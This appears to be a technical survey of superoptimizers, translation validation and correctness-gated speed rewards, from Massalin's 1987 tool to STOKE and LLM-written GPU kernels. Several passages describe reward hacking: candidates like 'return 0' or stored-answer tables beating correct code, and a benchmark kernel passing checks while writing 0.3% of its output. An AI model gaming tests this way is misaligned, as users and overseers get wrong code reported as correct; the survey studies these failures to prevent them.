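# Superoptimization and verified program optimization as precedent for safe speed rewards

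## What an optimizer must preserve and how that is checked

Program optimization means rewriting a program so that it runs faster but still does the same job. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do this routinely. Since 1987, researchers have also built superoptimizers, which search for the fastest or shortest code that computes the same function as a given piece of code. More recently, researchers have used language models for the task, some of them trained with running time as part of their score. All of these methods start from a reference program, whose behavior must be preserved, and produce candidates, which are proposed replacements for it.

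Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, write the task as a minimization with a constraint:

> minimize the running time of f′ on a fixed workload, subject to f′ = f

Here f is the reference program, f′ is the candidate, and the equals sign means that both return the same result on every input. Running time can be measured with a clock. Most of the difficulty is in checking the constraint, because it must hold for every input the program could receive.

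Three lines of Python show what happens without it:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    evens = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0]
    return len(evens)
```

This function takes longer to run on longer lists. A candidate whose whole body is `return 0` does less work and takes the same short time on any list, so an optimizer that scores only speed will rank it above every correct version. If candidates must also pass one test, that the list [4, 7, 10] gives 2, `return 2` wins instead. With ten tests, the winner may be a table of ten stored answers.

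An incorrect program can pass a benchmark's output check and be rewarded for its speed. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) had language models write GPU kernels, the small routines that run on graphics processors, for a benchmark called KernelBench. The benchmark compares each kernel's output with a reference output and then times the kernel. One kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output but was scored as 283 times faster. It passed because the correct values were so close to zero that they fell within the benchmark's error tolerance. An output of all zeros would have passed on 4 of the 60 problems. The researchers investigated this kernel only because a 283-times speedup was physically impossible for that operation. Another incorrect kernel, with a believable speedup of 1.741 times, was their best result for two days.

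### Equivalence, undefined behavior and refinement

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same result on every permitted input. For an unsigned 32-bit integer x, the expressions `x * 8` and `x << 3` (move the binary digits three places to the left) are equivalent. Processors can usually shift faster than they can multiply, so compilers replace the multiplication with the shift. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replacement as its textbook case of peephole optimization, which replaces a short instruction sequence with a more efficient one that does the same thing.

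In some languages, certain operations have undefined behavior, which means the language places no requirement on the result. Two examples in C are adding 1 to the largest signed integer and dividing by zero. A C program that does either may return anything or crash, and the compiler has still followed the language's rules.

Requiring equivalence is too strict when the language leaves the result undefined for some inputs. Suppose the reference program returns `(x * 2) / 2` for a signed 32-bit x, and the candidate returns `x`. If x is 1,073,741,824, the doubling overflows. On typical hardware, the unoptimized code wraps round to a negative number and returns −1,073,741,824, while the candidate returns the positive value. C doesn't define a result for that input, so the candidate is allowed to differ. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr note that compilers often change what code means, though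 in ways the language allows.

An optimizer's candidate must refine the reference program, which means that it matches the reference wherever the reference's behavior is defined and adds no new undefined behavior. Refinement is not symmetric. Replacing `(x * 2) / 2` with `x` is a refinement, but the reverse is not, because `x * 2` overflows for some values of `x`.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, spell the definition out for LLVM IR, the intermediate language on which the widely used LLVM compiler performs most of its optimizations. LLVM IR has two grades of undefined behavior. Division by zero is immediate: from that moment the program may do anything. An overflow can be deferred, in which case the operation yields a tainted value called poison, harmless until the program needs a real value, for instance to decide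 which way to branch. Refinement then comes down to three cases:

- If the reference program triggers immediate undefined behavior on an input, the candidate may do anything on that input.
- If the reference returns poison, the candidate may return any value, poison included, but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.
- If the reference returns an ordinary value, the candidate must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.

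Refinement and equivalence are the same when no undefined behavior can occur. Ye and colleagues can require equality because they work in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a pure function has a defined result on every input.

### Tests, proofs and a limit on both

The easiest way to check a candidate is to run it and the reference program on the same inputs and compare the results. This works on any code that runs, but it covers only the inputs tried. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Testers therefore try only a sample, sometimes a very small one. KernelBench draws five random inputs, all of one fixed array shape, according to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). A kernel that mishandles the leftover elements at the end of an array can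 pass at that shape and fail at others. For the same study, researchers ran a more varied randomized test against a high-precision reference on 24 kernels, nine of which had planted mistakes such as a missing square root. The test caught all nine and passed the 15 correct kernels.

Better tests evidently help. But those nine mistakes were ordinary ones of a kind the researchers already knew. Tests are less likely to catch the errors of an optimizer under pressure for speed, because any shortcut they miss raises its score. Ye and colleagues repeat Dijkstra's observation that tests can reveal errors but cannot establish that there are none.

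A proof covers all inputs at once. For example, `x * 8` equals `x << 3` for unsigned x because moving the binary digits one place left doubles the number, three moves multiply it by eight, and on overflow both versions lose the same high digits. But no algorithm can find a proof for every pair of equivalent programs. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the general result behind this limit, which is that no algorithm can decide a question about what programs compute unless the answer is the same for all programs.

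No algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent, because it could then also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. To see why, take any program A and any input i. Let T be a program that, given a number n, runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns n squared. Let S be a program that returns n squared straight away. T and S are equivalent if A stops on i, and they differ if A runs forever, because T then never returns anything. Deciding whether T and S are equivalent would therefore decide whether A stops on i. Equivalence is in one respect harder than halting, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no procedure can always confirm that two equivalent programs are equivalent, or that two different ones differ.

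The theorem concerns arbitrary programs. Loop-free code on fixed-width integers has finitely many inputs, so its equivalence is decidable, though checking it can be slow. Outside such restricted classes, an automatic checker must sometimes fail to reach an answer. An optimizer that discards every undecided candidate misses some speedups but lets no incorrect code through, whereas one that keeps them may accept incorrect code in the cases the checker can't decide.

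### Solvers and translation validation

Much of the automatic proving in this field uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, programs that decide whether some choice of values makes a logical formula over integers, bit strings or arrays true. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a 2011 introduction by Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner, describes how two components work together. The first treats each elementary statement as true or false and looks for a combination that makes the whole formula true. The second checks whether that combination is arithmetically possible. For example, given the formula "a < 3 and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)", the first component tries making a ≥ 5 true and a ≥ 3 false. The second rejects this because any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3, and it adds that fact to the formula. No combination remains, so the formula has no solution.

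To prove a claim, such a solver searches for a case in which the claim fails. For an optimizer, that case is an input on which the reference program is defined and the candidate either gives a different result or runs into undefined behavior. If no such input exists, the candidate is a refinement. Otherwise, the solver returns one as a counterexample. Rewriting `(x * 2) / 2` to `x` has no counterexample on signed integers. On unsigned 32-bit integers, where C defines overflow as wrapping round, the solver can return x = 2,147,483,648, which doubles to zero. Testing a handful of small values would not have revealed this error.

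Translation validation checks each output of an optimizing compiler against its input, instead of proving the compiler correct once. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the idea in *Translation Validation* (1998) for a compiler that turned SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings, into C. They wanted to avoid proving a whole compiler correct, because such a proof is very hard and has to be redone after every revision, which discourages improvements. Their analyzer took the source and output of a single run and produced either a proof script or a counterexample, a scenario in which the two behave differently. A separate proof checker, simple enough to verify almost by reading it, then examined the script.

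In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) applied the method to the GNU C compiler, comparing the program before and after each pass. His validator handled real code, including the compiler itself and the Linux kernel, and took about as much effort to build as one compiler pass. Running it made compilation four times slower. For some optimizations, it also raised false alarms in about 10% of functions because it could not prove that correct rewrites were correct. Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) built for LLVM IR, uses an SMT solver to check rewrites and covers loops only up to a set number of iterations.

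In principle, a validator works the same way wherever the output came from. Pnueli and colleagues stressed this about compilers, and it holds equally for code from a random search or a language model. In practice, Necula's heuristics relied on knowing what sort of changes the GNU compiler makes, so a validator of that kind would presumably raise more false alarms on freer rewrites.

### Speed as a reward

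In reinforcement learning a model produces an output, a scoring program assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A speed reward is a score that rises as the candidate gets faster. A correctness gate is a check that a candidate must pass before its speed earns any reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains about the simplest combination of the two:

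> reward = (cost of the reference program) ÷ (cost of the candidate) if every test passes, and 0 otherwise

The reward is a candidate's speedup over the reference program, or zero if it fails any test. A passing candidate that is twice as fast gets 2, and an unchanged copy of the reference gets 1. This reward can still favor a risky rewrite over copying. A rewrite that would be four times faster has an expected reward above 1 if its chance of passing is greater than one in four.

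Gating a speed reward on correctness does not by itself keep correctness up. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve competitive-programming problems. In one setup, they rewarded shorter running times only for correct solutions. This produced correct solutions 43.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% when they trained on correctness alone with improved tests. The share of solutions that were both correct and as fast as the quicker half of human submissions was 21.7%, compared with 20.6%. Ranking each solution against human submissions raised that share to 31.3%, with correctness about where it had been.

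Noisy timing was part of the problem. When Chambon and colleagues timed unchanged code on the machines that were also doing the training, its rank against human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average. An alternative is a cost model, a formula or simulator that predicts how long code will take without running it on the real machine. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses a processor simulator, so the same program always gets the same score. Simpler cost models assign a fixed value to each instruction. Liao and colleagues warn in their work on peephole optimizations that these models can approve rewrites that turn out slower.

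Where the correctness check runs matters as well as how strong it is. A check inside the search or training loop influences what the optimizer tries next, while a check at final acceptance affects only whether anyone uses the finished code. STOKE, a superoptimizer that searches instruction sequences, has both. Ye and colleagues describe it as using tests to approximate equivalence during the search, followed by a validation step at the end. The work is split this way because a search has to judge a great many candidates and proofs are slow.

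A strict final check keeps wrong code out of use, but if weak tests guide the search, it may produce little worth accepting. Weak tests probably do more harm in reinforcement learning, because every reward for a wrong program changes the model that will write the next one. When final acceptance also relies on tests, errors can get through. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels an optimization program had accepted. In their own system, the agent sees Lean's error messages while it works, but the final check runs on a fresh copy of the code, where the agent cannot alter the reference program or add an axiom to make the proof easier.

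A correct candidate can also be useless if its measured speedup isn't real. Three of the speedups that Agarwal and colleagues first recorded disappeared when they timed the kernels again. So the same questions apply to any system that rewards speed: what checks that a candidate is correct, whether that check runs in the loop or at the end, what scores the speed, and what wrong or useless results could still get through.

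## Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer, which tested first and proved later

Alexia Massalin wrote the first superoptimizer at Columbia University, for the Motorola 68020 processor. As Massalin (1987) explains in *Superoptimizer*, the tool took a short machine-language program and a list of permitted instructions. It tried every combination of those instructions, from shortest to longest, and stopped at the first that computed the same function as the original program. Because it had already tried everything shorter, this was the shortest program the listed instructions allowed.

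Massalin's superoptimizer used program length as a rough proxy for speed. One of its results computes an absolute value in five instructions without a conditional jump. It is longer than the usual method, but Massalin thought it might be faster on pipelined processors, where jumps are slow. The shortest program also depended on which instructions the search could use. Massalin's program for multiplying by 625 has seven instructions. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, pointed out that an address-calculation instruction can multiply by 5, so four of them and two register copies multiply by 625 in six instructions.

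### Four instructions for signum

Massalin's main example is signum, which returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative one. Sun's C compiler turned it into nine instructions, and clever assembly programmers could manage six. The superoptimizer found four:

```
add.l   d0,d0     d0 = d0 + d0
subx.l  d1,d1     d1 = d1 - d1 - X
negx.l  d0        d0 = 0 - d0 - X
addx.l  d1,d1     d1 = d1 + d1 + X
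```

The input x starts in register d0, and the answer ends up in d1. X is a single bit that holds the carry or borrow from the last arithmetic instruction. Doubling x pushes its sign bit out of the 32-bit register and into X, so X becomes 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The subtraction takes both d1 and X away from d1, which leaves −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and X keeps its value. The negation matters only for its effect on X. It subtracts the doubled x and X from zero, which causes a borrow unless both are 0, and they are both 0 only when x is 0. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds X.

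| x | d0 and X after `add` | d1 and X after `subx` | X after `negx` | d1 after `addx` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | −10, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −2,147,483,648 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | −1 |

The bottom row is the most negative 32-bit integer, −2³¹. Its double doesn't fit in the register, so d0 holds 0 and X holds 1. `negx` then subtracts both d0 and X from zero, according to the instruction's reference entry, *NEGX*. Zero minus zero minus one borrows, so X stays 1 and the program correctly returns −1. Massalin's published explanation, that `negx` sets the carry exactly when d0 is nonzero, is wrong for this input, because X would end at 0 and the program would return −2.

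### From Boolean formulas to test runs

The first version of the superoptimizer tried to prove each candidate equivalent to the reference program. A Boolean verifier expressed both programs' outputs as logical formulas over the input bits and compared the formulas term by term. A match proved that the programs were equivalent on every input. However, the formulas for a single addition could have around 2³¹ terms. The superoptimizer checked about 40 programs a second, which limited it to programs of up to three instructions.

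Massalin then added a faster test before the verifier. It ran each candidate on the processor with a few chosen inputs and compared the results with the reference program's. For signum, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminate programs that always return the same answer, return answers of only one sign, or return their own input. The test then tried every integer from −1024 to 1024. Most candidates failed on the first or second input, and the search rate rose to about 50,000 programs a second.

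With this test the superoptimizer found programs of up to 12 instructions, in several hours on a 16 MHz machine. The test was 1,250 times as fast, but that explains only part of the result. If each added instruction multiplies the number of programs by ten, a factor of 1,250 allows only about three more instructions. It also helped that the superoptimizer skipped any program containing a sequence known to be equivalent to a shorter one, and that it searched a narrow choice of instructions. Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, put Massalin's list for the long searches at 10 to 15 hand-chosen opcodes, or kinds of instruction.

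Massalin originally planned to prove the correctness of the few candidates that passed the tests. She found that such candidates very rarely failed the proof, and that the formulas for most programs of interest were too big to fit in memory. She therefore dropped the verifier from the search. Instead, she inspected the results by hand, which was feasible for programs of 4 to 13 instructions, and had yet to find an incorrect one.

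That record is encouraging, but signum shows how a mistake could have gone unnoticed. Suppose the third instruction were plain `neg`, which subtracts d0 from zero and ignores the incoming X. Motorola's *CPU32 Reference Manual* specifies that `neg` clears X when its result is zero, so the altered program is correct on every 32-bit integer except −2³¹, where it returns −2. It passes all of Massalin's listed tests. If the instruction list had included both `neg` and `negx`, their order would have decided which version the superoptimizer found first. Manual inspection might not have caught the error either, because Massalin's explanation of the carry is exactly true of `neg`, and anyone who checked the altered program by that reasoning would have approved it.

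Both methods had trouble with pointers. A pointer can refer to any address, so a formula has to take the whole memory as input, and even 256 bytes can hold 2²⁰⁴⁸ different contents. Massalin also tried the test-based check on programs with pointers and called the results inconclusive. The superoptimizer worked best when its instruction list contained only register operations, such as the four in signum.

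### What the two-stage filter saves

Massalin's speeds show why it pays to test before proving. Take a million candidates, and suppose that 0.1% of them, or 1,000, pass the tests:

> prove everything: 1,000,000 ÷ 40 = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours
>
> test everything, then prove the survivors: 1,000,000 ÷ 50,000 + 1,000 ÷ 40 = 20 + 25 = 45 seconds

Testing candidates first is about 550 times as fast as attempting a proof for every one, and both procedures accept the same programs. A candidate that fails a test differs from the reference program on that input, so it would also have failed the proof.

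The time the filter saves depends mostly on how many candidates pass it. If 1% pass, the proofs take 250 seconds and the total rises to 270 seconds. If half pass, the total is about three and a half hours. An optimizer that is good at passing tests, whether or not its code is correct, therefore makes the proof stage take longer and also makes it more necessary.

Dropping the proofs altogether would save only 25 of the 45 seconds in this example, and it would also remove the guarantee. Massalin had a stronger reason than time for dropping them, because the verifier checked 40 programs a second when they were very short but could not verify many longer ones.

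### The GNU superoptimizer and Denali

Torbjörn Granlund and Richard Kenner kept the tests but did not use an automatic proof. Their GNU superoptimizer simulates instructions in C instead of running them, so it can search for code for one processor while running on another. It builds programs recursively and tries only operands that already exist, which avoids generating many useless programs. It first tests each finished candidate on one set of random inputs. If the result is correct, it runs a longer test with typical values and then more random ones.

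Granlund and Kenner wanted to remove conditional jumps from the code that the GNU C compiler, GCC, produced for IBM's RS/6000. The superoptimizer found sequences of at most three instructions for all 16 integer comparisons they tried, though discussions with some of the processor's architects had led them to think that many of these sequences didn't exist. For example, the C statement `if (b <= c) a++`, with b and c unsigned, becomes two instructions. The first subtracts b from c, which sets the carry bit if b is no larger than c, and the second adds the carry to a. Granlund and Kenner added the best sequences to GCC by hand as patterns.

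They had never found an incorrect sequence, but they told users to check each one manually. The README that GNU distributes with the program repeats the warning and puts the practical limit at about five instructions. The longest sequence it mentions has seven instructions and took several weeks to find. Users of Aha!, a later superoptimizer of the same kind, choose the test values themselves. Its manual, *A Hacker's Assistant* (2008), recommends including 0 and the most negative number, and the latter would have exposed the faulty signum.

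Denali, described by Rajeev Joshi, Greg Nelson and Keith Randall in 2002, relied on theorem proving throughout. As Bansal and Aiken describe it, its designers supplied axioms about arithmetic and the processor, for example that addition is associative or that shifting a number left by one place doubles it. Denali matched these axioms against the reference program to find different ways of computing the same function. It then expressed the choice among them as a logical constraint and solved it to get the fastest version.

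Every candidate in this kind of search follows from the axioms, so there are no wrong ones to filter out. The search can also reach much longer sequences than exhaustive search. But its correctness depends on the axioms being true, and it can't find any optimization that needs a missing axiom. Bansal and Aiken went back to exhaustive search partly because they didn't want to rule out optimizations that nobody had thought of.

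### Learning peephole rules by test and proof

Sorav Bansal and Alex Aiken, at Stanford, wanted a superoptimizer fast enough to use every time someone compiled a program. They moved the slow search to a preparatory phase and saved its results as peephole rules. Their system collected short instruction sequences from compiled x86 programs and searched for more efficient replacements for all of them at once.

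The system handled nearly all of the x86's 300 or so opcodes, including those that read and write memory. Handling so many opcodes limited the search to replacements three instructions long, although each could replace up to six instructions. The system reduced the 162 billion possible three-instruction sequences to 3.1 billion by treating sequences that differed only in the names of registers and constants as one, and by leaving out instructions with a more efficient equivalent.

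Each remaining sequence went through three checks:

- The system ran it on two random machine states and condensed the results into a number, its fingerprint. If no collected sequence had the same fingerprint, the system discarded it. This stage handled about 500,000 sequences a second, at which rate 3.1 billion take under two hours.
- Sequences with a match ran on 18 machine states: one all zeros, one all ones and 16 random.
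- If the results still agreed, the system turned both sequences into Boolean formulas and gave them to a SAT solver, a simpler relative of the SMT solver that handles only true-or-false variables. It looked for a starting state from which the two sequences end differently.

A pair had to pass all three before it became a rule. The proof took into account the context, meaning which registers later code would read. For example, compilers sometimes swap two registers with three moves through a third register, and the x86 can do the same swap with a single exchange instruction. The exchange leaves the third register unchanged, so replacing the moves with it is valid only if later code doesn't read that register. An optimizer that misjudged the context could therefore apply a proved rule wrongly.

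Training on a range of programs produced about 2,100 rules for speed and 3,000 for code size. On six small array-processing routines, the optimized code ran between 1.7 and 10 times as fast as GCC's. On whole programs from a standard benchmark, the gain was 1% to 5% and varied between runs and machines. On code from Intel's compiler, it was under 1%. Bansal and Aiken scored speed with a formula based on memory accesses, branches and the cycle counts in Intel's manuals, after finding that readings from the processor's performance counters varied too much for such short sequences. The SAT solver therefore guaranteed that a rule was correct, but not that it saved time.

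### Why so few wrong programs passed

Bansal and Aiken reported that, "contrary to Massalin's experience", a number of pairs passed the tests but failed the proof. Most of these involved computations that discard information. Suppose the reference program returns 1 if b equals a + 1, and 0 otherwise. A program that always returns 0 is wrong, but it agrees with the reference on the all-zeros and all-ones states, and the chance that any of 16 random states reveals the error is about 1 in 270 million. It is also shorter than any correct version, so a search in order of length finds it first. Memory accesses caused similar failures, because a write through one pointer changes what another pointer reads only if both hold the same address, and two addresses were almost never the same in the test states.

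Massalin's searches were better protected. They used far more test values and mostly avoided memory, and functions such as signum and multiplication tend to give visibly wrong results when a program gets them wrong. A simple bound shows how much this matters. Suppose that N wrong candidates each fail on at least a fraction ε of all inputs, and that the k test inputs are random. The expected number of wrong candidates that pass every test is at most

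> N × (1 − ε)ᵏ

If a billion wrong candidates each fail on 2% of inputs, the expected number that pass 2,049 random tests is about one-billionth. The signum program with `neg` fails on only one input in 2³², so the same number of random tests would catch it about once in two million attempts. Massalin's inputs weren't random, so these calculations don't apply to them directly, but they suggest that her record depended a good deal on the kinds of function she chose.

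The bound also assumes that test results did not influence which candidates the search proposed. This was true of Massalin's exhaustive search, which tried programs in order of length regardless of which ones failed. When a search adapts to its test results, N has to count every program it could have reached, not only those it tried. For a language model writing ordinary source code, that number is astronomically large. Those programs include tables of stored answers, which would not fit in a dozen machine instructions. STOKE's guided random search also moves toward candidates that do better on the tests, so it can start from near misses that Massalin's program would have discarded.

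Massalin's success with tests alone is therefore weak evidence that tests are enough for an optimizer that learns from them. More tests help only if they cover the inputs where the candidates fail. Later superoptimizers get such inputs from the proof stage by adding each counterexample the solver finds to the tests.

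## How STOKE weighs correctness against speed

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) abandons exhaustive search, which had limited Massalin to short programs and few opcodes. Its superoptimizer, STOKE, makes millions of random changes to an x86-64 program. It decides which changes to keep using a single number, called the cost, that rises with both errors and slowness. STOKE draws on a large subset of the processor's nearly 400 opcodes, and one of its best results has 11 instructions. However, it gives up Massalin's guarantee, because a random search can miss the best program.

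### One number for correctness and speed

The cost of a candidate is a sum:

> cost = wrong output bits over all tests + penalties for crashes + latencies of the candidate's instructions

STOKE runs the candidate and the reference program on the same inputs, 32 by default, and counts the bits that differ in the registers and memory that later code will read. The penalties cover invalid memory accesses, floating-point exceptions and reads of undefined data. An instruction's latency is roughly the number of clock cycles it takes, which STOKE looks up in a table. (The paper prints the speed term with its sign reversed, which would make faster code cost more.)

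To see how this scoring works, suppose the reference program rounds a number up to the next power of two. A standard method subtracts 1, copies the leading 1 bit into every lower position, and adds 1. It turns 5 into 4, then 7, then 8 (in binary, 100, 111, 1000). Suppose also that STOKE scores two wrong candidates on four tests. One follows this method but omits the final addition, and the other always returns 0.

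| Input | Correct result | Result without the last step | Wrong bits | Wrong bits for `return 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 128 | 127 | 8 | 1 |
| 1000 | 1024 | 1023 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | | | 28 | 4 |

The first candidate is one instruction away from being correct, but it has seven times as many wrong bits as the program that does nothing. A power of two has a single 1 bit, so it always differs from 0 in one bit, while 7 and 8 differ in all four bits.

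With speed included, the correct program's penalty is 17, since the full method takes about 17 simple x86 instructions, counting one cycle each. The candidate without the last step gets 28 + 16 = 44, and `return 0` gets 4 + 1 = 5, which beats the correct program. With 32 tests of the same kind, `return 0` would get 33 and lose to the correct program. The number of tests therefore also sets how heavily errors count against speed. Even with 32 tests, getting one bit wrong on one test adds only 1 to the penalty, so a candidate with that error beats a correct program if it is two cycles faster.

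The project's README, *STOKE*, has a tutorial in which STOKE searches for a fast way to count the 1 bits in a 64-bit number. At one point in the search, the lowest-cost candidate had a cost of 9 but failed the tests. It consisted of two instructions, one that cleared a bit of the input and one that returned. The lowest-cost candidate that passed the tests had a cost of 15. STOKE records both, but only a candidate that has passed verification can become the final result.

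### Random moves and the acceptance rule

During the search, a candidate is a list of 50 slots, each of which holds an instruction or is empty. Every step proposes one of four moves:

- replace an instruction's opcode with another that takes the same kinds of operand
- replace one operand, which accounts for about half of all proposals
- swap two instructions
- replace a whole instruction with a random one, or empty its slot

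If the new program costs no more than the current one, STOKE accepts it. If it costs more, STOKE accepts it with probability

> exp(−β × (new cost − current cost))

Schkufza and colleagues set β to 0.1. A proposal that raises the cost by 10 then has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that raises it by 50 has less than a 1% chance. This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a large set of possibilities by random steps that each depend only on the current position. If the search ran forever, it would visit the lowest-cost programs most often. In a search of realistic length, it mostly moves toward lower cost but can still escape dead ends.

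The rule also lets STOKE stop testing a proposal early. STOKE draws its random number before running the tests, which fixes the highest cost it will accept. If the current cost is 40 and the random number is 0.5, the limit is 46.9, and STOKE can stop as soon as the running total exceeds it. On one benchmark, this almost tripled the number of proposals STOKE could evaluate per second, to a peak of more than 50,000.

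### Why wrong programs stay in the search

As in Massalin's superoptimizer, proofs are too slow to run on every candidate. On the benchmarks, the validator completed well under 100 proofs a second, while the emulator ran just under 500,000 tests a second. A proof also gives only a yes or a no. Nearly every random change to a program breaks it, so a search guided by proofs alone would have almost no way to distinguish one broken program from another, whereas the count of wrong bits shows which ones are closer to correct.

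Schkufza and colleagues discovered another reason from an early version of STOKE. That version started from unoptimized compiler output and reliably turned it into code about as good as GCC's best, but it rarely matched expert assembly. Compilers improve code through many small steps that each preserve its meaning, and a random search can follow the same path. The best code often uses a different algorithm, which no series of small correct steps reaches. The search would have to build the new algorithm alongside the old one, making the program slower as it went, and then delete the old one.

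STOKE therefore splits the search into two phases. Synthesis starts from random instructions and scores programs only on correctness, to find correct programs far from the original. Optimization starts from the original and any correct programs that synthesis found, and scores programs on both correctness and speed. It may still pass through incorrect programs on the way to faster ones. Each phase had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

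Synthesis works when the search can find parts of the answer separately and each part lowers the error score. Schkufza and colleagues made this more likely by giving credit for a correct value in the wrong place. Suppose the result 1111 belongs in register `al`, but a candidate leaves 0000 there and puts 1111 in `dl`. Under a strict count, four bits are wrong. The relaxed count uses the best-matching register and adds a small penalty for the wrong location, 1 in their example, so the candidate's error score is 1. On Montgomery multiplication, a routine used in cryptography, the relaxed version found code that passed every test. In the same time, the strict version did little better than a purely random search.

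This guidance fails on the rounding function. With 32 tests like those in the table, `return 0` has 32 wrong bits and the nearly complete program has 224. Even if one move could turn `return 0` into the nearly complete program, STOKE would accept it about once in 200 million attempts. Synthesis failed on this function and on two others where a simple wrong program is one bit away from the right answer. The optimization phase, starting from the reference program, still produced code comparable to the compilers'.

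In *Adaptive Restarts for Stochastic Synthesis*, Koenig, Padon and Aiken (2021) found similar dead ends in a simplified search for x OR (x shifted left by one). Some programs were correct except that they shifted a value right and then left again, which loses its lowest bit. These programs had a low cost, but the search took longer to finish from them than from its starting point. Counting failed tests instead of wrong bits would give both wrong candidates in the rounding example a cost of 4, which removes the false lead but also gives the search no direction. Koenig and colleagues instead ran many searches and gave most of the time to those with the lowest costs, while keeping the others going in case the leaders were stuck. This was between 1.7 and more than 10 times as fast as a search that never restarts.

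### The check before acceptance

When a candidate passes every test, STOKE calls its validator, which uses an SMT solver to compare the candidate with the reference program. If the solver proves them equivalent, the candidate's correctness cost is zero. If it finds a counterexample, the correctness cost for that check is 1, and STOKE adds the counterexample to the tests. From then on, the same mistake adds 1 to the correctness cost for each wrong bit it produces on that input. Schkufza and colleagues report that STOKE needed few failed proofs to build a set of tests that predicted correctness well.

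During the search, even a failed proof initially adds no more to the cost than a single clock cycle. But from the candidates it finds, STOKE may return only one whose correctness cost is exactly zero, however fast the others are. A badly chosen penalty for errors can therefore waste search time, but the final check still keeps incorrect code from being returned.

The validator makes two simplifications. It assumes that code reaches the stack only at fixed distances from the stack pointer, so each stack location can be treated as a named variable. It also treats 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown functions, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The second simplification is safe because it can make the validator reject a correct candidate but not accept a wrong one. However, with only that assumption about multiplication, the validator could not prove that several small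 multiplications add up to one large one, which the Montgomery result below requires. A later version of STOKE adds a few axioms about multiplication.

A sum of latencies ignores the processor's ability to run several instructions at once, so it can rank candidates' speeds in the wrong order. As a last step, STOKE therefore takes every candidate whose cost is within 20% of the lowest, times them on the real machine, and returns the fastest.

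### Results on 28 small functions

Schkufza and colleagues tested STOKE on 25 bit-manipulation functions from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of low-level programming tricks, and on three other routines. STOKE started from unoptimized code from the LLVM compiler. They compared its output with code from GCC and Intel's compiler, both with full optimization. STOKE generally matched them, and for seven of the 28 functions it found a different algorithm.

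STOKE's best-known result is for a Montgomery multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library. GCC's version multiplies in four parts and combines the results. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized code and found a version that uses a single instruction to produce the full 128-bit product. This version is 16 lines shorter than GCC's, 1.6 times as fast, and slightly faster than the assembly code experts had written for OpenSSL. Schkufza and colleagues believe that no faster x86-64 program exists for this function, though a random search cannot prove it.

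Another function takes x and three values a, b and c, and returns the next value in the cycle: b if x is a, c if x is b, and a if x is c. The book's version avoids branches with a series of bit operations, which GCC translated literally. STOKE replaced them with five instructions, including two conditional moves, which copy a value only if a condition holds.

On SAXPY, a routine that multiplies an array by a number and adds another array, STOKE used vector instructions to handle four elements at once, which neither compiler did. The code printed in the paper is wrong, because it multiplies and adds 16-bit values while the C source uses 32-bit integers. For example, with a = 1, x = 65,536 and y = 0, it would give 0 instead of 65,536. Almost any random test would expose this, so the mistake is more likely to be in the printed listing than in the code STOKE accepted.

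STOKE did worse than GCC on a loop that doubles every number in a linked list. It handled only loop-free code, so it could improve the body of the loop but could not keep the list pointer in a register from one pass to the next. Later extensions cover some loops and floating-point code where a set amount of error is allowed.

### Learning which changes to propose

STOKE picks its random changes from fixed, uniform distributions, so it is as likely to try a floating-point instruction as a bit shift in code that only manipulates bits. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to superoptimize programs*, trained the choice of moves and instructions by reinforcement learning. For each program, their training objective was

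> loss = (lowest cost reached in the search) ÷ (cost of the starting program)

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, made moves more likely if they had led to a new lowest cost. Bunel and colleagues trained on half of the *Hacker's Delight* tasks and tested on the other half. On the unseen tasks, STOKE's uniform choices reduced the cost to 54% of its starting value on average, and the learned choices reduced it to 32%. A neural network that also used the opcodes in the starting program did hardly any better, probably because the tasks were so similar. On 300 randomly generated test programs, uniform choices reduced the cost to 78% and the network reduced it to 62%.

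The learned version made 20,000 proposals a second and the uniform one made 60,000, and this slower rate offsets some of the gain. For one program, 100 steps with the learned choices gave better results than 400 uniform steps, but at those rates the two take about the same time.

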